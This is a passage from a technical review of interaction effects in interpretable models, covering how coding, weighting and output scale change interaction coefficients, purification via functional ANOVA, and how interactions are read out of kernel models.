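FAST scores only pairs, and the number of candidate groups grows rapidly with group size. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, use a neural network to choose which groups to include. They first train an ordinary network on all the features. Then they measure how strongly each feature affects the network's output and, later, how strongly the features in each group interact. For a pair, they take two inputs, swap the values of the two features between them, and compute the same alternating sum as 10 − 5 − 3 + 2. They square the sum and average the squares over many inputs. A larger group becomes a candidate only if enough of its subgroups have passed a threshold. Finally, they train a new model, a SIAN, which adds up one small network for each selected group.

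This rule resembles the other hierarchy rules but treats the pure interaction differently. Enouen and Liu prove that, with exact function values and independent features coded −1 and 1, the strength of a group is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain it. In 5 + z1z2, each mutation alone has a strength of 1, although neither has a main effect. Both pass, so the pair becomes a candidate. The guarantee applies to the function that the first network computes, so if that network has not learned the interaction, the later steps cannot recover it.

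The reader again sees a set of plots. For bicycle rental data, two of the plotted terms explain 84% of the variance. One is the interaction between the hour of the day and whether it is a working day, and the other is temperature. The interaction plot shows demand peaking at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days and staying steady through the afternoon on other days. A three-way interaction is much harder to show. Enouen and Liu displayed the joint effect of latitude, longitude and population on Californian house prices by drawing separate maps for low and high population in each of three regions.

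SIAN stores the weights of small neural networks, and its plots have to be computed from them. A network with two inputs and hidden layers of 16, 12 and 8 units has about 365 weights, and no single weight describes the interaction. Drawing the heat map requires evaluating the network over a grid of inputs. SIAN therefore makes explicit which features act together, but finding the shape of their effect takes extra work, though not much for two features.

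### Scoring systems

Scoring systems are at the other extreme. They use small whole numbers so that people can add them up in their heads. The running function is already a scoring system, since it starts at 2 points and adds 3 for the first mutation, 1 for the second and 4 more if both are present. Intensive care units use the SOFA score, which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems. SOFA also contains an interaction, because the two highest grades for the lungs require both poor oxygen levels and breathing support. This interaction appears as a line in a table, so the reader doesn't have to multiply variables.

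This format is the easiest to use in this group, but it limits what a model can express. When Enouen and Liu predicted deaths from intensive care records, SOFA had an AUC of 0.703 and SAPS II, another score of this kind, had 0.792. A SIAN with terms of order two or less reached 0.855. SIAN had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on records from the same collection, while the two scores came from earlier studies of other patients.

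### How short the lists turn out to be

"Sparse" can mean that a model uses few features, which reduces the measurements needed; has few terms, which makes the list of terms quicker to read; or has only low-order terms, which makes each term easier to understand. A model with a single term over ten yes-or-no features has only one term to read, but that term covers 1,024 combinations of feature values.

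| Task | Source | Features | Possible pairs | Main effects kept | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel consumption | Agrawal and colleagues | 6 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Pneumonia deaths | Caruana and colleagues | 46 | 1,035 | 46 | 10 |
| Hospital readmission | Caruana and colleagues | 3,956 | 7,822,990 | 3,956 | 500 |

The pneumonia model uses every feature but is sparse in both its number of terms and its interaction order. The readmission model is sparse only in interaction order, judging by how much a person would have to read.

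Premise 2 is therefore true of only some explicit models, and accuracy tests often used models with many interactions. Lou and colleagues found that GA2Ms predicted nearly as well as random forests, but they allowed up to 1,000 pairs per model. In their case study on ranking search results, they displayed the ten strongest curves and the ten strongest heat maps. They chose the limit of 1,000 because searching for the best number took a lot of computation, so models with far fewer pairs might have been as accurate.

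Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, counted the terms that fitted models kept in simulations. The true models had at most twelve terms, six main effects and six pairs. Glinternet kept 6,227 terms on average, 6,158 of them interactions, so its hierarchy rule did not guarantee a readable model. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani's method, uniPairs, fits a small regression for each pair with the two features and their product. It sorts the pairs by the product's p-value (a small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce so strong an effect) and cuts the list at the largest gap. A variant of the lasso then selects from the remaining pairs and the main effects. The resulting models had 10 to 12 terms.

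They also tested the method on real data about HIV drug resistance, with 1,005 virus samples and 69 mutations. It kept 24 main effects and four of the 2,346 possible pairs. They plot each pair as two lines, one for viruses with the second mutation and one for viruses without it. Lines that are not parallel indicate an interaction. For the running function, one line would rise from 2 to 5 and the other from 3 to 10. A virologist could go through four such plots in a few minutes. Glinternet predicted slightly better on these data but used many more interactions.

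The short lists also missed many true interactions in the simulations. On average, Glinternet found 49% of them and uniPairs about 20%, although the two were close in predictive accuracy. If a model has no term for a pair, it does not use that interaction, but the missing term is only weak evidence that the interaction doesn't exist.

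## One function, several sets of coefficients

A list of interactions is informative only if each item on it has one meaning, which is premise 3. A small change in how a laboratory records a mutation is enough to cause trouble. Suppose a second laboratory notes the absence of the second mutation instead of its presence, so that its feature is x2' = 1 − x2. Substituting this into the running function gives

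f = 3 + 7x1 − x2' − 4x1x2'

Both laboratories predict 2, 5, 3 and 10 for the same four viruses, but the interaction coefficient is 4 in one formula and −4 in the other. The coefficient of the first mutation also changes from 3 to 7, although both laboratories record that mutation the same way.

| Coding | Constant | First mutation | Second mutation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 = present, 0 = absent | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
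| The same, with the second mutation reversed | 3 | 7 | −1 | −4 |
| 1 = present, −1 = absent | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

With codes 0 and 1, a main effect is the effect of a feature when all the others are 0, so one laboratory lists the first mutation's effect without the second (3) and the other lists its effect with the second (7). With codes −1 and 1, a main effect is based on the feature's average effect across the values of the others. Gaining a mutation moves its code by two units, so the coefficient of 2.5 represents an average change of 5, halfway between 3 and 7. The interaction coefficient of 1 is multiplied by two for each mutation, which gives the same interaction of 4 as before.

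With only two yes-or-no features, both codings therefore preserve the interaction, 10 − 5 − 3 + 2, apart from its sign and unit. With a third feature, the pairwise coefficients also differ in meaning. In one coding, a pairwise coefficient describes cases where the third feature is 0, and in the other it describes an average over all cases.

### Short in one coding, long in another

The number of terms depends on the coding too. Take a rule that outputs 1 if all k features are on and 0 otherwise. With codes 0 and 1 it is a single term, x1x2…xk. Each x equals (1 + z)/2, so with codes −1 and 1 the rule becomes

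(1 + z1)(1 + z2)…(1 + zk) / 2^k

Multiplying this out gives 2^k terms, each with the coefficient 1/2^k. For ten features that is 1,024 terms, counting the constant.

Parity goes the other way. It asks whether the number of absent features is even or odd, and with codes −1 and 1 it is the single term z1z2…zk. With codes 0 and 1 it needs 2^k terms. For three features they are

−1 + 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − 4x1x2 − 4x1x3 − 4x2x3 + 8x1x2x3

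Park, Metzger and Thornton reanalysed 20 datasets that relate protein sequences to function, and concluded that interactions between mutations mattered less than earlier work had suggested. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied that the old and new models were equivalent. Most of the original analyses had used 0 and 1, relative to a reference protein, while the reanalysis used −1 and 1. Ordinary least squares gives identical predictions either way, and a linear formula converts one set of coefficients into the other. Their smallest example is a protein that works only when it has two particular mutations. Its model has one nonzero coefficient, equal to 1, in the 0/1 coding and four coefficients of 1/4 in the −1/1 coding.

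The codings are no longer equivalent once training includes a lasso penalty, because the penalty adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, which differ between codings. A sparse method can therefore find a short list of terms only if the function has one in the coding chosen beforehand. Dupic and colleagues suspect that 0 and 1 is the better choice for physical quantities such as binding energy, where they expect interactions to be occasional, but they call this speculation. The protein study *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein* found 260 significant terms out of a possible 8,192. It used a coding that averages over the other mutations, and coding with 0 and 1 would not necessarily give a similar count.

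### Contradictory heat maps

A GA2M has even more freedom, because anything that depends on a single feature can be included in that feature's curve or in a heat map that uses the feature. The table below shows four ways to divide up the running function. The middle columns give the heat map's value for each virus, with the first mutation written first.

| What the heat map seems to show | 0,0 | 1,0 | 0,1 | 1,1 | Rest of the model |
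|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus for having both mutations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 + 3x1 + x2 |
| A penalty for having at least one | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 2 + 7x1 + 5x2 |
| A penalty for having exactly one | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 + 5x1 + 3x2 |
| A bonus for matching, a penalty for not matching | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 + 5x1 + 3x2 |

All four models give the values 2, 5, 3 and 10, but a virologist who saw only their heat maps would interpret the same virus in four different ways.

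Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, start from this problem. They compare AND, which is 1 when both features are on, with OR, which is 1 when at least one is. These look like different kinds of interaction, but with codes −1 and 1 they are

AND = 1/4 + z1/4 + z2/4 + z1z2/4

OR = 3/4 + z1/4 + z2/4 − z1z2/4

The AND and OR interactions have the same pattern but opposite signs, though the paper calls them identical. The sign matters because the combined effect of the two features is larger than the sum of their separate effects with AND and smaller with OR.

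Their remedy is to count as interaction only what no lower-order term can express. For a pair, this means that the heat map h must satisfy two zero-mean conditions:

- for each value of x1, the sum over x2 of w(x1, x2) × h(x1, x2) is 0
- for each value of x2, the sum over x1 of w(x1, x2) × h(x1, x2) is 0

The weight w sets how much each combination of values counts. Each main effect must also average to zero over its own feature. A functional decomposition that meets these conditions is the functional ANOVA, and purification converts a model to this form without changing its predictions.

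The paper's algorithm does this by "mass-moving". Take the version with the bonus for both mutations, and let all four viruses count equally:

1. Average each row of the heat map, where a row holds x1 fixed. The row without the first mutation contains 0 and 0, so it stays as it is. The row with it contains 0 and 4, which average 2. Subtract 2 from that row and add 2 to the first mutation's curve, which now rises from 0 to 5. The rows are now (0, 0) and (−2, 2).
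2. Average each column. The column without the second mutation contains 0 and −2 and averages −1, while the other contains 0 and 2 and averages 1. Move these averages into the second mutation's curve, which now runs from −1 to 2. The rows are now (1, −1) and (−1, 1).
3. Check the rows again. Both average zero, so the heat map is pure.
4. Average the curves. They average 2.5 and 0.5, and moving both amounts into the constant makes it 5.

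The result is 5 + 2.5z1 + 1.5z2 + z1z2, which is the formula with codes −1 and 1. For yes-or-no features, purification with equal weights gives the same formula as that coding. When there are higher-order terms, the algorithm starts with the highest-order ones and moves their averages into the lower-order ones.

With equal weights, one pass is enough. With unequal weights, subtracting the column averages can unbalance the rows again, so the algorithm repeats. Lengerich and colleagues state that each step at least halves the remaining imbalance, but this doesn't always hold for strongly correlated features. If two yes-or-no features are each on half the time and have a correlation of 0.8, a step can leave 80% of the imbalance. But in their simulations, the first pass moved almost everything.

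### What purification changed on real data

Lengerich and colleagues purified a GA2M and a set of boosted trees that each used at most two features. Unlike a GA2M, the boosted trees don't fit main effects first.

On California house prices, the tree model's heat map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which was attributed to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. Models were also trained to imitate the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Many of the main effects that boosting learned directly had the opposite sign to those in the other additive models, and purification made the tree model's effects largely agree with theirs. An auditor checking whether a feature raises the score could therefore have got the wrong answer, even from a model that imitated COMPAS well.

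The GA2M changed less. In a model of deaths in intensive care, its curve for age barely moved. Its curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed noticeably because that feature's many interactions had absorbed some of its main effect.

Purification can also change the conclusion of a study. Earlier researchers tested whether random forests can find genetic interactions in several types of artificial data. The "interaction only" type used the formula x1x2, and the "synergistic" type used x1 + x2 + x1x2. After purification, the two interactions are equally strong, but the synergistic type has main effects three times as large. The original results had seemed discouraging for forests, but Lengerich and colleagues read them as showing that forests find interactions more easily among features with strong main effects.

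Software now handles part of this. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) describes purification as a step in training an EBM. Someone who reads heat maps from another program or an older model has to check whether the interactions were purified.

### Which cases count

The averages in the algorithm depend on the weights, so a purified model depends on the population it refers to. If the two mutations occur independently, in fractions q1 and q2 of viruses, the purified running function is

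f = constant + (3 + 4q2)(x1 − q1) + (1 + 4q1)(x2 − q2) + 4(x1 − q1)(x2 − q2)

Setting q1 and q2 to 0 gives the original formula, and setting both to 1/2 gives the one with codes −1 and 1. Setting q1 to 0 and q2 to 1 gives the second laboratory's formula. Choosing a coding therefore means choosing a reference population. With the same model, the main effect of the first mutation is 3.4 in a hospital where 10% of viruses carry the second mutation and 6.6 in a hospital where 90% carry it.

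In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyze conventions for choosing one set of coefficients in models of DNA and proteins. They call such a convention a "gauge", a term from physics. One common gauge puts all the weight on a single natural sequence, another weights all sequences equally, and both belong to the same family.

They then fitted a single pairwise model to nearly 160,000 variants of a protein, GB1, that differ at four positions. With all variants weighted equally, the strongest positive interactions are between a small amino acid at position 54 and one of five amino acids at position 41. They also gave all the weight to variants with leucine or phenylalanine at position 41 and glycine at position 54. With these weights, changing position 41 lowers binding by 3.39 units on average (on a logarithmic scale) and changing position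 54 lowers it by 3.75, while the interaction raises it by 2.85. The first change nearly destroys binding, so the second can reduce it little further. Both interpretations are useful, and neither is obvious from the other's coefficients.

Lengerich and colleagues hold that the correct weights are the true frequencies in the population, but these have to be estimated from limited data. They tried equal weights, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two, and the choice of weights sometimes changed the curves greatly. Equal weights don't have to be estimated, but they count impossible inputs, such as houses located in the ocean, as much as real ones.

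### Correlated features and missing combinations

Correlation between the mutations changes the heat map even when each mutation stays as common as before. Suppose 40% of viruses carry neither mutation, 40% carry both, and 10% carry each one alone. The purified main effects are still 5 and 3, but the heat map becomes 0.4 for the matching viruses and −1.6 for the others, so the rarest viruses now have the values furthest from zero. This follows from a formula in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026). For two yes-or-no features, the size of each pure interaction value is inversely proportional to the frequency of its combination.

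The main effects are also no longer separate. In this population f has a variance of 13.64. The first mutation's main effect accounts for 6.25 of it, the second's for 2.25 and the interaction for 0.64. The remaining 4.5, a third of the total, arises because the two main effects tend to occur together, and the decomposition has no rule for assigning it to either.

With three features, one reasonable convention can give a feature an effect when another gives it none. *DNAMite* (2024) lists two conventions, which are to fit everything jointly and then purify, or to fit and freeze the curves first, as an EBM does. Suppose all four viruses are equally common in the previous section's pure interaction, 5 + z1z2, and a laboratory measurement z3 equals z1z2 in 90% of cases. The function doesn't use z3, and purification gives z3 no effect. Fitting the curves first gives z3 an effect of 0.8, because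 it is the only feature that is predictive on its own.

If some combinations never occur, even one convention may allow several sets of coefficients. Suppose no virus carries both mutations. The remaining outputs are 2, 5 and 3, and 2 + 3x1 + x2 reproduces them without an interaction. If the two mutations always occur together, only 2 and 10 remain, and the difference of 8 can be assigned to either mutation or to both. Ferrere and colleagues prove that the decomposition is unique when every combination of categories can occur. They point out that otherwise any GAM-like model of sparse categorical data has this problem. Their mushroom dataset has 22 features with about 10^14 possible combinations, but only 8,124 observed mushrooms. Main effects alone, with 86 coefficients, reproduce the classifier almost perfectly. Other sets of coefficients would do so too, and the reason to choose this one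 is its simplicity.

For continuous features, the proofs need limits on how strongly the features depend on each other. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires that the joint density never fall below a fixed fraction of what it would be under independence. Two correlated, normally distributed features violate this in their tails. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) requires weaker conditions, which rule out one group of features determining another, as date of birth determines age, and dependence that comes arbitrarily close to that. Ordinary correlated features can satisfy these conditions.

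### Log-odds and probability

Changing the scale of the output can create an interaction, remove it or reverse its sign. For example, the product of two positive variables has an interaction, but its logarithm is a sum and has none.

This matters for most explicit classifiers because they add up their terms in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert the sum into a probability p. If a patient's log-odds are −3 + 2x1 + 2x2, where x1 and x2 are two risk factors, the interaction coefficient is zero.

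| Risk factors present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 0.047 |
| Either one alone | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 1 | 0.731 |

On the probability scale, the interaction is 0.731 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.047, or about 0.24. Patients with both factors have a risk 24 percentage points higher than the separate effects would add up to. On the relative scale, the interaction is negative. Each factor alone multiplies the risk by about 5.7, so without an interaction, both together would multiply it by 32, but they multiply it by only 15. The same patients therefore show a positive interaction, none or a negative one, depending on the scale.

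Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, brought the problem to economists' attention. They reviewed 72 economics articles that used such terms, and none had interpreted the coefficient correctly. *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, by Norton, Wang and Ai, explains that the interaction in probability can be nonzero when its coefficient is zero, so a significance test on the coefficient does not test the interaction in probability. That interaction also varies from person to person. If a third factor adds 2 to the log-odds in the example, the four log-odds become −1, 1, 1 and 3, and the interaction in probability changes from 0.24 to −0.24. The interaction in probability can also be negative when the coefficient is positive, as the statistics blog Data Colada explains. With log-odds of −1 + 2x1 + 2x2 + 0.5x1x2, for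 example, it is about −0.22.

The right scale depends on the question. A health service that wants to know how many extra patients will fall ill needs probabilities. For a measured physical quantity, scientific theory may determine the scale. Dupic and colleagues argue, for example, that binding energies should add up without any transformation. They simulated a protein with four real pairwise interactions and fitted a model without any. The model's errors looked like the effect of a curved measuring scale, and a researcher who corrected for the curve would have hidden the interactions.

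### Does a stated convention solve the problem?

This is largely a matter of bookkeeping. Once the coding, the weights and the output scale are stated, each coefficient has one meaning, as a length does once its unit is given. Each convention also suits a particular question. Dupic and colleagues recommend 0 and 1 for following how an antibody evolves from a known starting point, and averages for studying selection in a population that mixes its genes.

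Models without terms above order two also depend less on the choice of coding and weights than their heat maps suggest. For any two features and a fixed output scale, the alternating sum over four cells of their heat map is the same under every coding and every set of weights, apart from sign and unit. It is 4 in all four heat maps of the running function, and 0.4 + 1.6 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 4 in the correlated population. The value of a single cell, however, depends partly on the coding and weights. Posfai and colleagues show that purification with independent weights adds no new pairs to these models, although it may add main effects.

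Choosing a convention is harder than choosing a unit of measurement. Converting metres to feet requires no data, but purified coefficients change with the population, so a hospital whose patients change has to recompute them even if it keeps the same model. Stating a convention also does not supply outputs for combinations that nobody has observed. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that the orthogonality behind their decomposition is a choice, and that a different choice could give a different decomposition.

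The reply helps kernel models and tree ensembles just as much, because a convention applies to a function however a computer stores it. Once someone fixes the coding, weights and scale, the kernel and tree versions of the running function have the same interaction as the formula, with the same single meaning. Premise 3 therefore doesn't favor the explicit model, whose only possible advantage is that its coefficients take less work to extract.

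## Kernel models: what the implicit form hides and what can be recovered

How much work it takes to extract an interaction from a kernel model depends mostly on the kernel. A kernel model's output is a weighted sum of similarities to the stored training examples, s1 to sn:

f(x) = a1·k(s1, x) + a2·k(s2, x) + … + an·k(sn, x)

This is the dual form. It has one weight per example, whereas the explicit form has one coefficient per term.

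### From four weights to one interaction

In the virus example, the kernel (1 + x1z1 + x2z2)² reproduced the running function, f = 2 + 3x1 + x2 + 4x1x2, with these weights:

| Stored virus (z1, z2) | Output | Weight a | 2 × a × z1 × z2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 8/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | −5/3 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

The last column adds up to the interaction. The reason becomes clear when the kernel is multiplied out:

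(1 + x1z1 + x2z2)² = 1 + 2x1z1 + 2x2z2 + x1²z1² + x2²z2² + 2x1x2z1z2

Only the last part contains x1x2, so the model's coefficient for x1x2 is the sum of 2 × a × z1 × z2 over the stored viruses, which is 4. The other coefficients are calculated the same way. The constant is the sum of the weights, 2. The first mutation contributes 2x1 + x1², which equals 3x1 when x1 is 0 or 1.

This works for any number of features. With 1,000 features and 1,000 examples, each of the 499,500 feature pairs needs a sum over all the examples. The total is about half a billion small products, which is not much for a modern computer.

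Real data are noisy, so fitting them exactly is rarely a good idea. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method, adds a constant λ to each example's similarity with itself before solving for the weights. With λ = 1, the recovered interaction in the virus example is about 2.1 instead of 4. The readout still gives the fitted model's exact interaction, but training has shrunk that interaction, as the lasso does.

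### The kernel interaction trick

Agrawal and colleagues proved a much more general connection between the two forms. They start from an explicit Bayesian model with a coefficient for every feature, every square and every pairwise product. The prior gives each coefficient its own variance and assumes no correlation between coefficients, so its covariance matrix is diagonal. Every such prior corresponds to a kernel in a family built from polynomial kernels, and vice versa. The kernel version is a Gaussian process, a kernel model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. Both versions assign the same probabilities to the data, so they make the same predictions.

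The kernel in the virus example belongs to this family. Its prior variance is 2 for x1, 1 for x1² and 2 for x1x2. The data determine only the first mutation's total effect of 3, and the fit divides it between x1 and x1² in proportion to their prior variances, giving 2 and 1.

The kernel interaction trick is the step that reads coefficients back. To get the interaction of two features, the program evaluates the fitted function with neither feature on, with each one on alone and with both on. It then computes the same alternating sum as 10 − 5 − 3 + 2. Because the four outputs have a joint normal distribution, the calculation also gives the coefficient's standard deviation. (As printed, the theorem's weights for an interaction leave one squared term in the answer. The alternating sum removes it.)

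The implicit form makes fitting faster. With p features and N examples, one step of fitting takes time proportional to pN² + N³, compared with p²N² + N³ for the explicit form using the best standard algebra. For 1,000 features and 100 examples, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 11 million operations for the implicit form and 10 billion for the explicit one. Reading each additional coefficient then takes a small amount of time that does not grow with p. Reading all of them still takes time proportional to p², because the number of coefficients grows with p², so the total running time is linear in p only if the reader looks at just the main effects and a limited selection of pairs.

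Agrawal and colleagues compared their model, SKIM, with the all-pairs lasso and with glinternet, Lim and Hastie's hierarchical method. In one test, they took the highly correlated features of a residential building dataset and simulated a response that depended on five of the features and all ten pairwise interactions among them.

| Method | Main effects: correct | Main effects: false | Pairs: correct | Pairs: false | Total squared error |
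|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKIM | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Glinternet | 3 | 19 | 3 | 18 | 9.3 |
| All-pairs lasso | 2 | 5 | 3 | 21 | 14.3 |

SKIM's advantage was that it made no false discoveries, though like the other two methods it missed seven of the ten true pairs. Agrawal and colleagues also added columns of random numbers to the car data, so any interaction with an added column had to be false. With 100 such columns, the all-pairs lasso selected 99 false pairs, glinternet two and SKIM none. With 200, the counts were 78, 38 and none. SKIM also had the smaller error on most of 36 fully simulated datasets, although all of these obeyed strong hierarchy, which SKIM's prior favors.

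The paper shows SKIM's running times only in a graph and describes them as "competitive" with those of the two lasso methods. Sampling every coefficient of the same Bayesian model directly took orders of magnitude longer. The formulas suggest that a SKIM step takes less computation than a lasso step when there are more features than examples. With many examples, the N³ term makes SKIM slow.

SKIM is therefore both an explicit interaction model and a kernel model. It computed the four readable terms for the car data, each with a margin of error, from a kernel. For pairwise polynomial models, it makes little sense to call one form interpretable and the other a black box, since anyone who has the kernel form can compute the explicit one.

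### Why the Gaussian kernel is harder

Many kernel models use the Gaussian kernel, k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²), in which similarity falls with the squared distance between two inputs and the width σ sets how fast. The kernel is the product of a factor that depends only on x, a factor that depends only on z, and exp(x·z / σ²), where x·z = x1z1 + x2z2 + …. Since exp(t) = 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + …, the last factor contains every power of x·z, and the mth power produces products of up to m different features. *Bayesian Approximate Kernel Regression with Variable Selection* (2015) treats this as an advantage for genetics, because researchers don't have to decide beforehand how many orders of interaction to include.

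The implicit form is a disadvantage for anyone who wants a list of the model's terms. *Explicit Approximations of the Gaussian Kernel* (2011) gives the number of products of degree r or less among d features, including powers of single features, as (d + r choose r). For 100 features and degree four, that is about 4.6 million. The Gaussian kernel's series is infinite, so cutting it off at any degree gives an approximation of the model.

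Grouping the terms by the features they involve at least makes the list finite. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, use the fact that the Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per feature. They write each factor kj as 1 + (kj − 1) and multiply out. Every group of features S then gets its own term:

f_S(x) = sum over stored examples of a × (product of (kj − 1) over the features in S)

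In the virus example, suppose the kernel width makes each mismatched mutation halve the similarity. An exact fit to the running function has weights of 8/9, −4/9, −28/9 and 104/9, in the same order as before. The term for the pair is a heat map with the values 26/9, −7/9, −1/9 and 2/9. Its alternating sum is 2/9 + 1/9 + 7/9 + 26/9 = 4, which equals the interaction in the running function. Extracting it took one pass through the stored examples.

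These four cells have not been purified. If the features are independent, purifying them only requires changing the formula to subtract each factor's average instead of 1 and multiply by the averages of the factors outside the group. When all four viruses are equally common, the average here is 3/4, and the heat map becomes 1, −1, −1, 1, which is the purified interaction from the previous section. Kernels in general have no such formula, as Agrawal and Broderick point out, and even finding out which features the model uses can require searching all possible inputs.

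The main difficulty with the Gaussian kernel is therefore the number of groups. Twenty features form more than a million groups, and nothing in ordinary training sets any group's term to exactly zero. A virologist can quickly get an answer about two particular mutations, but has to search the groups to find out which mutations interact.

### Kernels that keep the orders apart

A kernel can also be designed so that its interactions are easier to find. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) builds a kernel as a sum of pieces, one for each order of interaction. The first-order piece adds up the similarities on single features, the second-order piece adds up their products over all pairs, and so on. If the single-feature similarities are Gaussian, the highest-order piece is the ordinary Gaussian kernel. Training fits a variance for each order, so the fitted variances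 should indicate which orders matter.

Adding up all the groups one by one would take far too long, but there is a shortcut. For pairs,

sum of ki × kj over all pairs = ½ × [(sum of ki)² − (sum of ki²)]

Similar formulas for the higher orders reduce the work from about 2^D steps to D², where D is the number of features. On a dataset of concrete strength, Duvenaud and colleagues found that first-order terms accounted for 71% of the variance, and their model had a mean squared error of 0.089, compared with 0.157 for a Gaussian kernel. On pumadyn-8nh, a benchmark with eight features, the eighth-order term accounted for 99.5% of the variance, which suggests that accurate prediction requires a joint effect of all eight features.

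That conclusion was wrong. In *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022) modeled the same benchmark with equally good predictions, and two curves and one heat map accounted for over 99% of the variance in their model. The older model was misleading because its higher-order terms could absorb lower-order effects, the same problem that purification solves for heat maps. Lu and colleagues demonstrated this with data from x1² − 2x2 + cos(3x1)sin(5x2). Nine fits from different starting points gave three different solutions, and in one of them the interaction term had absorbed part of both main effects.

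Their remedy, the orthogonal additive kernel, builds purification into the kernel. It removes from each feature's similarity the part that would allow an effect with a nonzero average. In the virus example, suppose again that a mismatch halves the similarity, and that all viruses are equally common. The similarity of two viruses on one mutation then changes from 1 to 1/4 if they match and from 1/2 to −1/4 if they differ. An exact fit with this kernel needs no later purification step. It consists of separate pieces equal to 5, 2.5z1, 1.5z2 and z1z2, where z1 and z2 are now the mutations coded −1 and 1.

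The restriction sacrificed little accuracy in their tests. Over 24 regression datasets the average error was 0.475, compared with 0.484 for support vector machines and 0.455 for gradient boosting. Over 29 classification datasets the average accuracy was 87.2%, slightly above boosting's 87.0%. On a physics dataset with five million examples, the model reached its best AUC of 0.865 with only ten terms, five curves and five heat maps. The best neural network in the comparison had an AUC of 0.867. Lu and colleagues had limited that model to pairs to save computing time, but on the smaller regression datasets they allowed every order and found that third order was enough.

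The construction assumes independent features. As *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) notes, the usual averaging formula no longer isolates pure interactions when features depend on each other. Agrawal and Broderick give the example of a weight-loss drug that lowers body mass index by 100x1x2 − 50 percent, where x1 and x2 are standardized measures of exercise and protein consumption. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, the average decrease is 40%. A decomposition that treats them as independent gives an average decrease of −50%, which would mean the drug raises body mass index, because it overcounts the rare people who exercise a lot and eat little protein.

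Agrawal and Broderick's method, SKIM-FA, first fits the model as if the features were independent, because this is fast, and then converts the terms to the real distribution. It extends SKIM to curved effects and higher orders. Unlike SKIM, it can set a feature's scale to exactly zero during training, which removes the feature. They tested it on simulated data with 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, five of which mattered. The table shows how many features each method selected.

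| Source of the signal | SKIM-FA | Glinternet | All-pairs lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% pairs, 1% main effects | 5 correct, 9 false | 5 correct, 120 false | 5 correct, 144 false |
| Half pairs, half main effects | 5 correct, 0 false | 5 correct, 40 false | 5 correct, 213 false |
| Main effects only | 3 correct, 0 false | 4 correct, 5 false | 4 correct, 6 false |

The comparison somewhat favors SKIM-FA, because several of the true effects were curved and the two lasso methods fit only straight lines and their products. When there were no interactions, SKIM-FA missed two of the five features. It also selects features rather than individual terms and keeps every pair among them, so the 14 features in the first row produce 91 pairs, of which only ten are real interactions.

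### Shapley values for kernel models

Another approach divides each prediction among the features instead of listing interactions. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added. For a virus with both mutations, compared with a virus that has neither, the values are 5 and 3, each being the mutation's own effect plus half the interaction.

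Before such methods, users of kernel models often looked at the lengthscales, which set how fast similarity falls as each feature changes. In *RKHS-SHAP*, Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021) object that lengthscales describe the whole model rather than a single prediction, and are hard to compare between yes-or-no features and continuous ones. To calculate what the model would predict, on average, if some features were unknown, their method averages similarities over the data instead of generating artificial cases. But a model with d features has 2^d possible groups of known features, so the method still has to sample from them.

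For product kernels, Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet give an algorithm that computes the exact Shapley values of all d features without sampling, in time proportional to d²n, where n is the number of stored examples. They also measured sampling error for a Gaussian-kernel model. With 10 features, 200 sampled groups gave a relative error of about 0.005. With 50 features, 200 groups gave an error above 9, and reducing the error to about 0.05 took 100,000 groups.

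*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that handles much larger problems. The method includes each of the other features with probability t and averages over all values of t from 0 to 1. For a product, this turns the sum over all groups into the integral of a polynomial in t, and a standard rule computes the integral exactly from about d/2 values of t. On a survival analysis problem with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes per explanation. Allowing an error of up to one millionth reduced that to 0.36 seconds. The method works for product kernels and several other kinds of model.

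Speed is no longer the main obstacle for these kernels, but Shapley values do not provide the interaction. The formula 2 + 5x1 + 3x2 has no interaction term, yet it gives the double mutant the same Shapley values, 5 and 3. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet leave the extension to interaction scores for future work.

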